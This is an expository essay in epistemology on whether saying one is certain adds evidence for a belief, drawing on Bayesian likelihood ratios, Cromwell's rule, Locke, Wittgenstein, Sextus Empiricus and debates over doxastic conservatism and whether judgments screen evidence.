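# Whether saying that a belief is certain adds evidence for it

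## What it means to call a belief certain

People often support a claim by saying that they are certain of it. Suppose a visitor asks two colleagues in an office when the last train leaves. Both answer 11:40, and one of them adds "I am certain". Neither gives any grounds for the answer, so both answers are bare assertions. The visitor learns nothing new about the train from the extra words, only that one colleague was willing to say them. Whether her willingness should make anyone more confident about the train is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A court faces the same question when it hears a confident witness, as does a buyer whose supplier promises that a product is certainly safe.

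The word "certain" makes the question harder than it looks, because people use it for several things that can come apart.

### Kinds of certainty

Psychological certainty is a person's complete conviction. Epistemic certainty is the highest standing a belief can have given the grounds for it, whatever the believer feels. English speakers mark the difference, though loosely. Beddor, in *New Work for Certainty*, observes that "I'm certain that the butler did it" usually conveys the speaker's conviction, and can be true even if that conviction is irrational. "It's certain that the butler did it" makes a claim about the strength of the speaker's position. If it later turns out that somebody framed the butler, a detective who said "It's certain" has to take it back. If she had said "I'm certain", she would still have described her own conviction correctly, even though she was wrong about the butler.

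A third kind of certainty is declared certainty, the act of saying that one is certain. A fourth is credence 1, the highest value on a numerical scale of belief.

A person can be certain of something without any reason to believe it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, John is psychologically certain that it is raining in Paris but has no reason to think so. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) allows for a belief that has the highest possible standing but whose holder doesn't realise this, and so feels less confident than she is entitled to. A student who has proved a simple theorem and checked every line, but still dreads the marking, is in a similar position. Beddor discusses a milder case, the unconfident examinee, who answers the questions in a history exam hesitantly but always correctly. His examiner would naturally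 say that he knew the answers but was not certain of them. Beddor thinks the examinee's doubts about his own memory could be quite reasonable, and concludes that knowledge requires less than certainty of either kind.

A person can be unable to give up a belief without being convinced of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son is innocent of a gruesome murder, yet is tortured by doubt.

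People can say they are certain whether or not they feel sure or have good evidence. A salesman who has never measured a part, and privately thinks the odds are about even, can tell a customer he is certain it will fit. People can also be certain without saying so, as when a juror is completely convinced but stays silent.

A belief can be true, even necessarily true, without being certain for the person who holds it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it could not have been false, and the Internet Encyclopedia calls this kind of necessity objective certainty. But a mathematician without a proof still has reason to doubt the conjecture, so it is not certain for her.

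A norm connects conviction to grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia attributes to Locke the principle that people should proportion their opinions to their evidence, meaning whatever information they have that bears on the truth of the claim. Under this principle, people may be psychologically certain only of what is epistemically certain. This explains why it sounds odd to say "It's certain that he did it, but I'm not certain that he did". It may also explain why a declaration of certainty sounds like support. A speaker who follows the norm and reports complete conviction must have excellent grounds, so a listener can easily mistake a report of conviction for a report of grounds. But that inference is reliable only to the extent that the speaker follows the norm, and John does not. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, makes a related point about belief in general, that attributing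 a belief to someone describes how she takes the world to be without crediting her with any particular level of justification. Here, a belief is justified to the extent that the believer's grounds support it.

### Credence and the weight of evidence

Most beliefs fall between complete conviction and complete ignorance, and numbers help to describe them. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested a way to measure one in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000). Suppose one ball is drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. A person's credence in an event is the proportion of red balls that would make drawing a red ball exactly as uncertain, for that person, as the event. For example, someone who thinks the 11:40 departure is exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball when 90 of the balls are red has a credence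 of 0.9 in it.

Bets offer another way to measure credence. Someone who regards 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany has credence 0.8 that it is. This measure is imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions a person who dislikes the anxiety of gambling so much that she turns down a cheap bet on something she firmly believes. Still, betting shows why credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true.

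Credence also differs from felt conviction. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that a person remains certain that 2 + 2 = 4 while thinking about lunch and feeling nothing about arithmetic. If bets are the test, credence 1 would mean accepting any wager on the claim that offered some gain, however terrible the loss if the claim were false. People hesitate over such wagers even on matters they call certain, so by that test much of what they call certainty falls short of credence 1.

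New evidence should change a credence, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial. Write H for the claim and E for the observation:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before the observation. The last is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) gives a version of the formula in which the new credence in H is proportional to the old credence multiplied by P(E given H). Dividing the version for H by the version for not-H cancels the constant of proportionality and gives the odds form used here.

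A technician has a box of batteries that came from one of two production lines. Her credence that it came from the faulty line is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. She knows that 60 per cent of batteries from the faulty line fail a load test, against 10 per cent from the sound line. She tests a battery and it fails. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and her credence rises to 0.6. If the battery had passed, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, the odds would have dropped to 1 to 9, and her credence would have fallen to 0.1. If a second battery also fails, and failures are independent given the line, she multiplies by 6 again and reaches odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. If both lines print their labels in blue, a blue label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her credence unchanged.

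Evidential weight is how far a piece of information should move a reasonable person's credence. The likelihood ratio measures this well because it does not depend on where the person started. A second technician who began at 0.5 would go to about 0.86 after one failed battery. Her credence would change by a different amount from her colleague's, but both would multiply their odds by 6. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, worked with the logarithm of the odds, which he called plausibility. On that scale, the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up.

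The same arithmetic applies to hearing someone say "I am certain". The speaker's tone and sincerity matter only to the extent that they change the ratio. If people said those words just as often when they were wrong as when they were right, hearing them would add no evidence, like seeing the blue label.

### Credence 1 and Cromwell's rule

Under Bayes' rule, evidence can change any credence except 0 and 1. Suppose a third technician gives credence 1 to the box having come from the sound line. Her odds on the faulty line are 0 to 1, and multiplying them by 6 for each failure leaves them at 0. She could test the whole box, watch every battery fail, and still have no reason under the rule to change her mind. A colleague who started at 0.999 would think the faulty line more likely than not after four failures in a row, and one who started at 0.999999 would need eight.

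Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach from a finite starting point. To reach 1, a person would need an observation that would be impossible if the claim were false, but in practice an instrument may misread or a memory may fail.

Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid" to hold a probability that no evidence could alter. In his 1980 paper he proposed an extra requirement that no possible value of a quantity should get probability zero if the quantity has a finite number of possible values. He suggested calling this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, advises keeping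 probability 1 for what logic can show to be true and 0 for what it can show to be false. Lindley's own example of something exempt from the rule is the millionth digit of pi, which a long and accurate calculation can settle.

A person can also give an assumption a credence of 1 without noticing. Lindley describes a scientist who models a string of ones and zeros as independent tosses with a fixed chance of one half. After a hundred zeros in a row, he still gives probability one half to the next digit being a one. He has never said that he is certain of anything, but in using this model he gives zero credence to any other chance, so he learns nothing from the hundred zeros.

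Not everyone accepts the rule in this form. Bayesians, who study how credences should fit together and change, disagree about whether consistency alone requires a credence strictly between 0 and 1 for every claim that could have been otherwise. Some would go further than Lindley and withhold 1 from logical truths too, which has some merit, since a sensible person might refuse to stake her family's safety on a theorem. Timothy Williamson, by contrast, gives probability 1 to more claims than Lindley does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on certainty, he holds that everything a person knows is part of her evidence and so has probability 1 on that evidence. He avoids Lindley's rigidity by denying that it must keep that probability, because later discoveries can destroy the knowledge. Moreover, the proof that a credence of 1 survives all new evidence covers only evidence that had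 some positive probability beforehand. Under Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability, a person can update on events of probability zero and thereby lose a certainty.

A person can still say "I am certain" about a train without making a mistake. Psychological certainty does not have to be permanent. Someone can be wholly convinced of a belief and then give it up when she meets compelling evidence against it. If the confident colleague would back down on seeing a timetable that listed 11:20, her credence was below 1 all along, and her words are better read as a report of strong conviction. Taken literally, as a claim to credence 1, they would mean that no timetable could correct her, which would not be a good reason to trust her about trains.

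### Three people, three questions

Whether saying that a belief is certain adds evidence for it depends on who is assessing the evidence. Suppose a colleague says she is certain that there is a train at 11:40. She already has grounds for her belief, such as a memory of the timetable on the platform. For her, the question is whether being certain, or saying so, gives her any reason to believe it beyond that memory.

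The visitor has no access to the memory, so the remark's value to him as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely she is to say "I am certain" if the train does leave at 11:40 than if it does not. That depends partly on calibration, or how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of such statements that prove true. It also depends on what her answer would have conveyed without the extra words, since some philosophers hold that a plain assertion already presents the speaker as certain.

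Another person has heard about the colleague's memory, gone to the platform, and read the same timetable carefully. He needs to know whether her certainty should still affect his belief now that he has examined the grounds himself, perhaps because it suggests that she knows something else, or whether he has already learned from the timetable everything he could learn from her certainty.

The answer may differ among these people. The remark might reasonably make the visitor slightly more confident in 11:40, even though it gives the colleague herself no new reason to believe it.

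## The view that declaring certainty adds nothing

The simplest answer to the visitor's question is that the colleague who says "I am certain" has told him nothing useful beyond "11:40". Her belief is as good as her memory of the timetable, and saying that she is certain improves neither. If so, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1, both for her and for anyone who hears it. John Locke defended a similar view against people who claimed divine inspiration, Ludwig Wittgenstein against a philosopher who claimed to know that he had hands, and the ancient sceptics against anyone who stopped giving reasons.

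### Conviction without proofs

Locke added a chapter called "Of Enthusiasm" to the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published in 1700. Enthusiasm then meant a misguided conviction that God had inspired one directly. Critics often accused the Quakers of it because Quakers said an inner light guided them.

Locke opens the chapter with his rule that people should proportion belief to evidence, and he treats following it as the mark of a person who loves truth. Self-evident propositions are exempt because they need no proof. For any other proposition, assurance that goes beyond the proofs must come from something other than the love of truth, such as a person's interests or inclinations. Suppose the evidence in a trial supports a credence of 0.7 in the defendant's guilt, but one juror is completely convinced. On Locke's account, something other than the evidence, perhaps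 a dislike of the defendant, explains her extra conviction. She can't offer that conviction as a reason to think him guilty, because it didn't come from anything that bears on his guilt.

Locke thought that religious enthusiasts mistook their certainty for evidence that God had spoken to them. "They are sure, because they are sure," he wrote, although they described their conviction as seeing a light or feeling the hand of God. He didn't deny that they saw something, but he asked whether they saw that a proposition was true or that God had revealed it. These are different, because a man can see that a theorem in Euclid is true without any revelation. An idea that enters his head without his knowing its source need not have come from God either.

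Boespflug and Pasnau, in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, reconstruct Locke's argument that the enthusiast reasons in a circle. Locke recognised two grounds for beliefs that fall short of knowledge: a person's own experience and reasoning, and the testimony of others. An enthusiast who announces that the Second Coming is near has not seen it happen and cannot work it out by reasoning, so he must be relying on testimony from God. Such testimony would be excellent, since God neither deceives nor errs, but the enthusiast needs some way to tell that it came from God. Locke allowed that outward signs could show this. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed, and even then he did not go to Pharaoh until God had turned his rod into a serpent. An enthusiast with no such sign can say only that he firmly believes the message to be a revelation. If asked why he believes it so firmly, he answers that it is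 a revelation, so each claim is supported only by the other.

Locke concluded that the strength of a belief is "no evidence at all" that it is right, since "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". His example was St Paul, who was confident that he did well to persecute the Christians. Locke also pointed out that zealots on opposite sides are equally sure.

Robert Barclay, the leading Quaker theologian, had an answer in his 1678 defence of Quaker beliefs, a copy of which Locke owned. Barclay held that the inner light compels assent by its own clearness, just as the principle of non-contradiction does, and so needs no outside check. Locke could hardly deny that some truths are clear in themselves, because he exempted self-evident propositions from his own rule. He replied that in those cases the mind perceives how the ideas in the proposition fit together, as when someone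 sees that three is more than two. No one can perceive the date of the Second Coming in this way.

Boespflug and Pasnau think the reply leaves a difficulty. When Locke explains why anyone should trust these perceptions, he too says that they are irresistible, like bright sunshine. In a letter of 1695 he even wrote that, after a careful reading of the New Testament, he found the teaching of the Gospel clearer than the noonday sun. If irresistibility is all that ultimately supports the most basic truths, Locke cannot say that a feeling of compulsion is never evidence. But he can still say that it isn't evidence for claims that nobody could see to be true just by thinking about them, such as the departure time of a train.

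### What an assurance leaves open

Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion by looking at what people do with the words, without any theory of grounds. *On Certainty* (Wittgenstein, 1969) responds to G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who claimed to know for sure such things as "Here is one hand" and "The earth existed for a long time before my birth". Its remarks are first drafts that Wittgenstein wrote in the last eighteen months of his life. P. M. S. Hacker, who edited and translated the new edition (2025), adds that the original editors selected them from notebooks that also dealt with colour and with other people's minds. They are better read as a series of attempts at a problem than as a finished theory.

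Most of them concern "I know" rather than "I am certain". Wittgenstein saw no great difference between the two, except where "I know" is meant to mean "I can't be wrong". He thought witnesses in court could say "I am certain" wherever they now say "I know".

A listener cannot infer that something is so from another person's saying "I know it is so", even if the speaker is not lying. If Moore knows that he has a hand, then he has one, because nobody can know something false. But a listener has only Moore's statement that he knows, and people sometimes have to say "I thought I knew". The speaker has given an assurance that he cannot be mistaken, and someone still has to establish that he is right about that. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will carry a lorry and adds that she cannot be wrong. A driver who doubted the first statement has no new way to check it, and now has to check the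 second as well.

Wittgenstein used "subjective certainty" to mean psychological certainty, which people express with the word "certain" to convince others. He contrasted it with objective certainty, which for him requires that a mistake be impossible. He noted that the same conviction may accompany either knowledge or false belief. He compared certainty to a tone of voice. Someone who has checked a calculation may say in a confident tone that it is right, but he relies on the checking, not the tone. Likewise, a mathematics teacher does not begin by assuring the class that he knows that a + b = b + a.

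On this account, a person should say "I know" only when she has something to support the claim. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, explain that for Wittgenstein a person says "I know" when she is ready to give compelling grounds, and that Moore chose the word because it expressed the greatest degree of conviction. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, similarly takes Wittgenstein to reserve knowledge for what people achieve by completing an enquiry. Wittgenstein thought that Moore's having hands was already settled for Moore and everyone else before any enquiry began, so Moore's assurance added nothing.

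A comparison in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* closely fits the colleague and her train. He imagines someone who is unsure whether he has remembered a departure time correctly and checks by picturing the timetable page. If nothing can test the picture, it cannot confirm the memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to assure oneself that its report is true. Every copy comes from the same press and would carry the same report even if it were false. A speaker who says "11:40", then "I am certain", then "I am absolutely certain" may be drawing on one memory three times. The comparison fits the colleague better than the visitor, though, since he might learn from the extra words how clear her memory is.

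### Matching one bare assertion with another

The oldest argument for the view is about debate. Sextus Empiricus was a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). Sceptics of his school practised matching every argument with an equally strong opposing one, which led them to suspend judgement. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* lists five modes, or patterns of argument, for bringing about this suspension of judgement.

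Suppose a doctor says that a certain herb cures fever. The sceptic asks for a reason, then for a reason for that reason. The doctor can keep giving reasons forever, use his original claim to support one of them, or stop and insist that his last reason needs no support. The sceptic answers the third option with the mode of hypothesis. Sextus argues that if the doctor deserves belief when he simply assumes something, then the sceptic is "no less worthy of credence" when he assumes the opposite.

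Sienkiewicz (2013), in *Five Modes of Scepticism*, concludes from contrasts Sextus draws elsewhere that, for Sextus, to hypothesise a claim is to assert it without any support. In a passage about signs, Sextus speaks of a "mere assertion" and says that anyone who relies on one will be unconvincing. Sienkiewicz treats the mode of hypothesis as a limiting case of the sceptics' general method. A sceptic normally has to find an argument as strong as his opponent's, but doesn't need one here because the opponent has offered none.

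Sextus's reasoning also applies to declarations of certainty, though he does not discuss them in this passage. Anyone can add "I am certain" to any claim, so if the doctor could strengthen his claim with those words, the sceptic could use them to strengthen the denial.

Sextus Empiricus adds two more objections. If assuming something helped to prove it, the doctor might as well assume his conclusion and skip the intermediate steps. And someone who assumes a truth when he ought to prove it makes people suspect it. The second objection goes further than the view that declaring certainty adds nothing, because it implies that the declaration can count against the belief. For example, a buyer who asks a manufacturer for test results and hears only that the manufacturer is certain may reasonably become less confident in the product, since a firm with good results would probably have produced them.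 The reply would then have a likelihood ratio below 1.

Sextus relies on a symmetry between sentences. The sceptic need not believe the opposite hypothesis, because he puts it forward only to show that the doctor's assumption has no special standing. The two sentences are equally unsupported, but a patient may be able to see that the doctor is sincerely convinced and that the sceptic is contradicting him for the sake of argument. Whether this gives the patient any reason to side with the doctor depends on whether conviction has any connection with truth, which the mode of hypothesis leaves open.

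### From "does not prove" to "is no evidence"

Locke, Wittgenstein and Sextus had different opponents, but the view that declaring certainty adds nothing draws on an argument common to all three:

1. People can be completely convinced of false claims as well as true ones.
2. Someone who declares that she is certain reports her conviction and gives no grounds for the claim.
3. So she could make the same declaration, just as sincerely, if the claim were false.
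4. If she could make the declaration just as sincerely when the claim is false, the declaration is no evidence for the claim.
5. So her declaration is no evidence for the claim.

Nobody disputes premise 1, and step 3 follows from the first two premises. Premise 4 is false. Batteries from the sound production line sometimes fail the load test too, yet a failed test multiplied the technician's odds on the faulty line by 6. If premise 4 were true, the failed test would not have been evidence of the faulty line. Nor would a fever be evidence of infection, or a wet pavement evidence of rain, since a fever can occur without infection and a pavement can be wet without rain.

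The argument runs together two conditions. Write H for the claim and C for the fact that a person is convinced of it. Conviction fails to prove the claim if it sometimes accompanies error:

P(C given not-H) > 0

Conviction is no evidence for the claim only if, like the blue label on the batteries, it is equally common either way:

P(C given H) = P(C given not-H)

St Paul's mistake is enough to establish the first condition. The second is a claim about frequencies, so examples of confident error cannot establish it, however many there are. A critic would also need to know how often people are just as confident when they are right, and Locke, Wittgenstein and Sextus do not offer that comparison.

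Wittgenstein mostly doesn't need one. The first condition is enough to support his claims that a listener cannot infer the fact from the assurance and that the assurance does not suffice. In one remark he does say that a reliable man's assurance that he knows "cannot contribute anything", but he seems to be thinking there of claims about which a mistake is logically impossible. Anyone who understands such a claim already sees that it cannot be mistaken, so they learn nothing from the assurance.

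Locke's "no evidence at all" requires the second condition, and he can defend it better than his examples suggest. He calls the enthusiasts' persuasion "ungrounded", and in a 1682 letter to the philosopher Damaris Cudworth he defined enthusiasm as a firm religious persuasion for which a man has no proofs or not enough of them. So he is asking what conviction is worth without adequate proofs. This removes the most obvious reason to expect conviction to go with truth, which is that good grounds tend to produce both.

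Suppose a die lies under a cup. Anna has looked under the cup and Ben has not, but both are convinced that the die shows a six. Anna would very probably be convinced of this if the die showed a six and very probably not if it showed anything else. Ben's conviction is equally likely whatever the die shows, so someone who knows that he had no grounds for it learns nothing more about the die from how sure he is. In this sense, Ben's lack of grounds screens off his conviction. Locke can replace premise 4 with the weaker premise that conviction without grounds is as likely to accompany error as truth, and his argument then works against the enthusiasts.

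It also covers much less. The colleague who remembers the timetable on the platform is more like Anna than Ben, but the visitor doesn't know this, and Locke gives him no reason to assume that she is like Ben. Another difficulty is that people can have grounds they cannot state. A nurse may be sure that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. Locke asserts, without argument, that any assurance beyond a person's proofs comes from inclination. The nurse's conviction may instead be a response to signs that she has seen but cannot name.

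Premise 2 also needs qualifying, for a reason Wittgenstein himself gives. He imagines not knowing whether a man has had a hand amputated. If the man is trustworthy, Wittgenstein would believe his assurance that he has two hands. If the man says he knows it, this means he has been able to make sure, for instance because bandages no longer cover his arms. Wittgenstein believes him because he accepts that the man could make sure. A sceptic who doubts whether there are any physical objects does not accept this, so Moore's assurances are useless against him.

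The visitor has no such doubts about timetables. If a trustworthy colleague tells him that she knows the train leaves at 11:40, he learns that she has probably had a chance to check. She has indicated that she has grounds without saying what they are. Elsewhere Wittgenstein says that even the most trustworthy man's assurance that he knows something cannot by itself satisfy him that the man knows it, only that the man believes he does. This is consistent with the concession, because an assurance can make it more probable that someone knows without proving it. The concession applies most clearly to "I know", which implies that the speaker has made sure. It also applies to "I am certain" if the colleague uses it in place of "I know", as Wittgenstein's witness could, but much less clearly if she is only reporting how sure she feels.

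## The view that conviction supports the belief of the person who has it

Unlike the visitor, the colleague who is certain that there is an 11:40 train already believes it. Some philosophers think that this alone gives her a reason to go on believing it. Others think she has a reason because the claim seems true to her. Locke would have counted only her proofs as reasons to believe it.

### Believing and seeming

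Doxastic conservatism is the view that holding a belief gives a person some justification for it. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, wrote in 1980 that anything people find themselves believing has "some presumption in its favor", unless their other beliefs explicitly contradict it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, he considered this the lowest degree of justification.

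Gilbert Harman's version, from 1986, is that someone who fully accepts a claim is justified in continuing to accept it unless she has a special reason to stop. He pointed to how much people forget. Most people who can name the capital of Mongolia cannot say where they learned it, and they would have few beliefs left if they gave up every one whose grounds they had forgotten.

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, defends a similar principle as an account of memory. He suggests that it rests on a broader presumption, in the spirit of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, that any belief was formed properly and deserves trust until someone has reason to doubt it.

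Michael Huemer's view, phenomenal conservatism, starts from appearances instead of beliefs. It holds that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has grounds for doubt, called a defeater. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer counts several kinds of experience as appearances. It can seem to him that there is a squirrel outside the window, that nothing completely blue is also red, or that his last meal was a tomatillo cake. A defeater may be evidence that the claim is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. It may also be evidence that the appearance is unreliable, as when someone learns that a red light is shining on an object that looks red.

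An appearance is not a belief, because a visual illusion persists after the viewer stops believing it. Strong belief can also exist without an appearance. Huemer describes Sally, who cannot bear the thought that her son is a criminal and so believes that a court wrongly convicted him. However sure she is, Huemer's principle gives her no justification, because her belief does not come from how things seem to her.

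Neither view gives much support to someone who is certain rather than merely convinced. Chisholm's presumption and Huemer's "at least some justification" are both modest, and neither principle makes the justification grow with the strength of the conviction. McGrath says that in the ordinary case it does not. If he knows what his earlier evidence was, he argues, now believing the claim does not make it rational for him to be more strongly convinced of it.

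Both views are about states of mind, so neither gives any weight to saying "I am certain." The salesman who declares a certainty he doesn't feel gets no support from either view. The colleague does believe what she says about her train, but any justification this belief gives her was there before she spoke.

### Getting something for nothing

In 1983, Richard Foley raised an objection to doxastic conservatism that Huemer accepts. Suppose an auditor's evidence of fraud falls just short of justifying the belief that it occurred, and she forms the belief anyway. If believing adds some justification, her belief now has enough, and she has made it reasonable simply by adopting it. Huemer thinks his own view avoids this objection. He sees nothing odd in saying that the auditor would be justified if it also came to seem to her that there was fraud and she had no grounds for doubt.

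McGrath offers two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that a second source of justification need not add to the first. He already knows that Lincoln is the capital of Nebraska, and hearing it again from a friend does not make him more justified in believing it. This doesn't help with the auditor, because her evidence was not enough on its own. His second reply does help, because it restricts the principle so that believing supports a belief only when the believer lacks special information about her past evidence. The auditor remembers her evidence, so her believing adds nothing to it.

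A related worry is that a belief reached by bad reasoning could become rational as soon as someone held it. Suppose a gambler decides that red is due because black has come up six times, and then justifies keeping the belief by the fact that he has it. McGrath answers that the gambler has everything he needs to see his mistake, and that this counts against him even if he never sees it. This answer applies only to mistakes that ordinary thinking could uncover. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that Bertrand Russell later showed to be inconsistent with Frege's other beliefs. Seeing the inconsistency took brilliance, so McGrath thinks Frege was rational to believe the axiom until Russell told him about the problem.

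David Christensen's 1994 paper against conservatism uses a simpler case, in which he tosses a coin, it lands out of sight, and he decides to believe that it came up tails. Conservatism seems, absurdly, to justify this belief. He also believes that India has more people than the United States, and this belief is reasonable even though he cannot remember where he learned it. Christensen explains the difference by his other beliefs. He thinks he learned about India from a reliable source and that someone would have corrected him by now if he were wrong, but he has no such beliefs about the coin. If he is right, merely holding a belief does not help justify it in either case.

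Hamid Vahid, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doxastic conservatism, finds the comparison flawed. Christensen never had any evidence about the coin, so he has not forgotten any. He has not really lost his evidence about India either, since he still remembers that his source was reliable and has forgotten only which source it was. The two cases therefore don't settle what to say about someone who has forgotten all the evidence for a belief. They do count against Chisholm's unrestricted principle. McGrath's restricted principle does not support the belief about the coin, because Christensen knows that he never looked.

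Christensen also objected, in a 2000 paper, that conservatism lets people favour their own beliefs merely because they hold them. McGrath replies that the presumption of trust applies to all beliefs, whoever holds them. This answers the objection, but it also means that a person who appeals to her own conviction must grant the same presumption to the belief of someone who disagrees.

Phenomenal conservatism also faces difficult cases. Peter Markie imagines looking at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, having it seem to him that someone planted it on April 24, 1914. Michael Tooley imagines a man to whom it just seems that he should kill everyone outside the one true religion. Huemer accepts that such people could have some justification for their beliefs. He adds that any real person would have plenty of defeaters, such as knowing that people cannot tell when a tree was planted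 by looking at it. He also says that a belief may have some justification but far too little for someone to act on it when lives are at stake.

A case from Susanna Siegel is harder for Huemer. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Without her knowing it, this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. On Huemer's principle, the look of his face now gives her some justification for a belief that had none. Some of Huemer's allies reply that Jill is at fault as a person although her belief is now rational. Even if they are right, someone who knew why Jack's face looked angry to her would not treat the look as evidence about Jack.

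### One piece of evidence or two

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks what a person should make of her own judgments. Suppose someone has evidence E, judges rationally on that basis that p is true, and knows that she has done so. Call the fact that she made this judgment J. For the colleague, E is her memory of the timetable and J is the fact that she has concluded 11:40. Weatherson sees three ways to count her evidence:

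1. She has two pieces of evidence, E and J.
2. She has one, because E absorbs whatever force J has.
3. She has one, because J absorbs whatever force E has.

Each answer has something in its favour. Other people who know that she is rational can treat J as evidence, so it seems strange that she cannot. But she made the judgment only because of E, so counting both looks like counting E twice. She also should not ignore E, since she has it.

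Weatherson argues against the view that a person's judgment (J) replaces the evidence (E) it is based on. On this view, she can treat her own judgment as evidence, as other people do, without counting E twice. He compares this to the way a detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Perhaps people likewise gather evidence to reach a judgment, and can set the evidence aside once they have one.

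Weatherson argues that this would lead a doctor to practise bad medicine. Helen has been on duty for 12 hours, and she knows that doctors at that stage are usually too cautious. She is immune to this tendency but has no reason to think so. She concludes that a patient should probably have 100 micrograms of a drug, though on some realistic explanations of the symptoms the drug would do harm, and further tests would rule these out. If her judgment had replaced her evidence, Helen could reason that because she thinks the drug is probably right and doctors in her position are too cautious, she should prescribe it at once. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good practice, because she still has the evidence that the drug might be harmful.

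This case is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks that J replaces E could agree that Helen should order the tests. They could explain this by her duty of care, even if she ought to be more confident in the drug. Weatherson himself says that what a doctor should do does not always match what she should believe.

His regress argument is better. If the judgment J replaces the evidence E, then the person presumably makes a new judgment on the basis of J, which replaces J, and another which replaces that. She never arrives at any evidence that she can keep. One way out would be to require judgments that stay the same when the person takes account of having made them. Weatherson tests this with a baseball forecaster who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his credence is x, the rational credence y is

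y = x + sin(2πx)/50

If his credence is 0.75, the formula requires him to lower it to 0.73. Applying the same correction again would lower it to about 0.71, and further corrections would keep moving it towards one half. The formula leaves only credences of 0, ½ and 1 unchanged. But when a much stronger team plays at home, his credence that it will win should be high and still below 1, so the requirement cannot be right.

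The other solution is to stop after the first judgment. Weatherson thinks it is more natural to stop at the evidence. For example, a woman who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, whatever she thinks of her arithmetic.

Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives a reason to resist that last claim. In its example, Alicia uses logic to reach a conclusion about some birthdays and is 0.99 confident in it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes such confident conclusions wrong 30 per cent of the time, even when the person feels clear-headed. Christensen thinks her credence should fall to about 0.7, even if her reasoning was in fact perfect. She should treat herself as a measuring device and ask how often such a device is right when it gives that reading. She must not argue that her conclusion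 is true, that she reached it, and that the drug therefore did not affect her.

Weatherson would let Alicia keep a conclusion that her evidence does in fact support. The dispute between them is unresolved, but neither position implies that her certainty supports itself. Alicia's credence changes because of what she has learned about the drug. If confident conclusions like hers were right 99 per cent of the time, the same test would give the 0.99 she began with.

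### Counting certainty twice

Weatherson does not choose between the two remaining answers, and in one passage he counts E and J as two reasons for the same belief. Counting both risks raising a person's confidence without any further check of the facts. Suppose a man in bed wonders whether he locked the back door. His evidence leaves him at even odds, but he notices that he feels fairly sure he locked it. If he treats this feeling as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, his odds become 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. He then notices that he is surer than before and multiplies by 3 again, reaching 9 to 1. Two more rounds take him to 27 to 1 and then 81 to 1, a credence of almost 0.99, though he has not checked the door. If he had started with a feeling that he left it unlocked, the same steps would have made him just as confident of that.

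He went wrong by using the same ratio each time. Odds may be multiplied by a likelihood ratio only if it takes account of everything already counted. If E is the evidence he has used and J is his noticing that he is sure, the right ratio is

P(J given H and E) / P(J given not-H and E)

From the second round on, his growing confidence came from his own multiplication, which would have given the same result whether or not he had locked the door. So the ratio for those rounds is 1. He is like Wittgenstein's reader, who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true.

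In the first round, however, the man's feeling of sureness may come from a faint memory of turning the key. If he had not already counted that memory, the feeling is new evidence, and a ratio of 3 could be right. The same is true of the nurse's conviction about her patient, but only until she works out what she has noticed.

### When the grounds are forgotten

The case for treating conviction as evidence is strongest when a person has completely forgotten her grounds for a belief, because she then has no remembered grounds to count twice. For example, McGrath is confident that ancient Rome and Carthage fought three Punic Wars. He is more confident of this than that it will rain later in the week, even though he has just read the forecast and can offer hardly any evidence about the wars.

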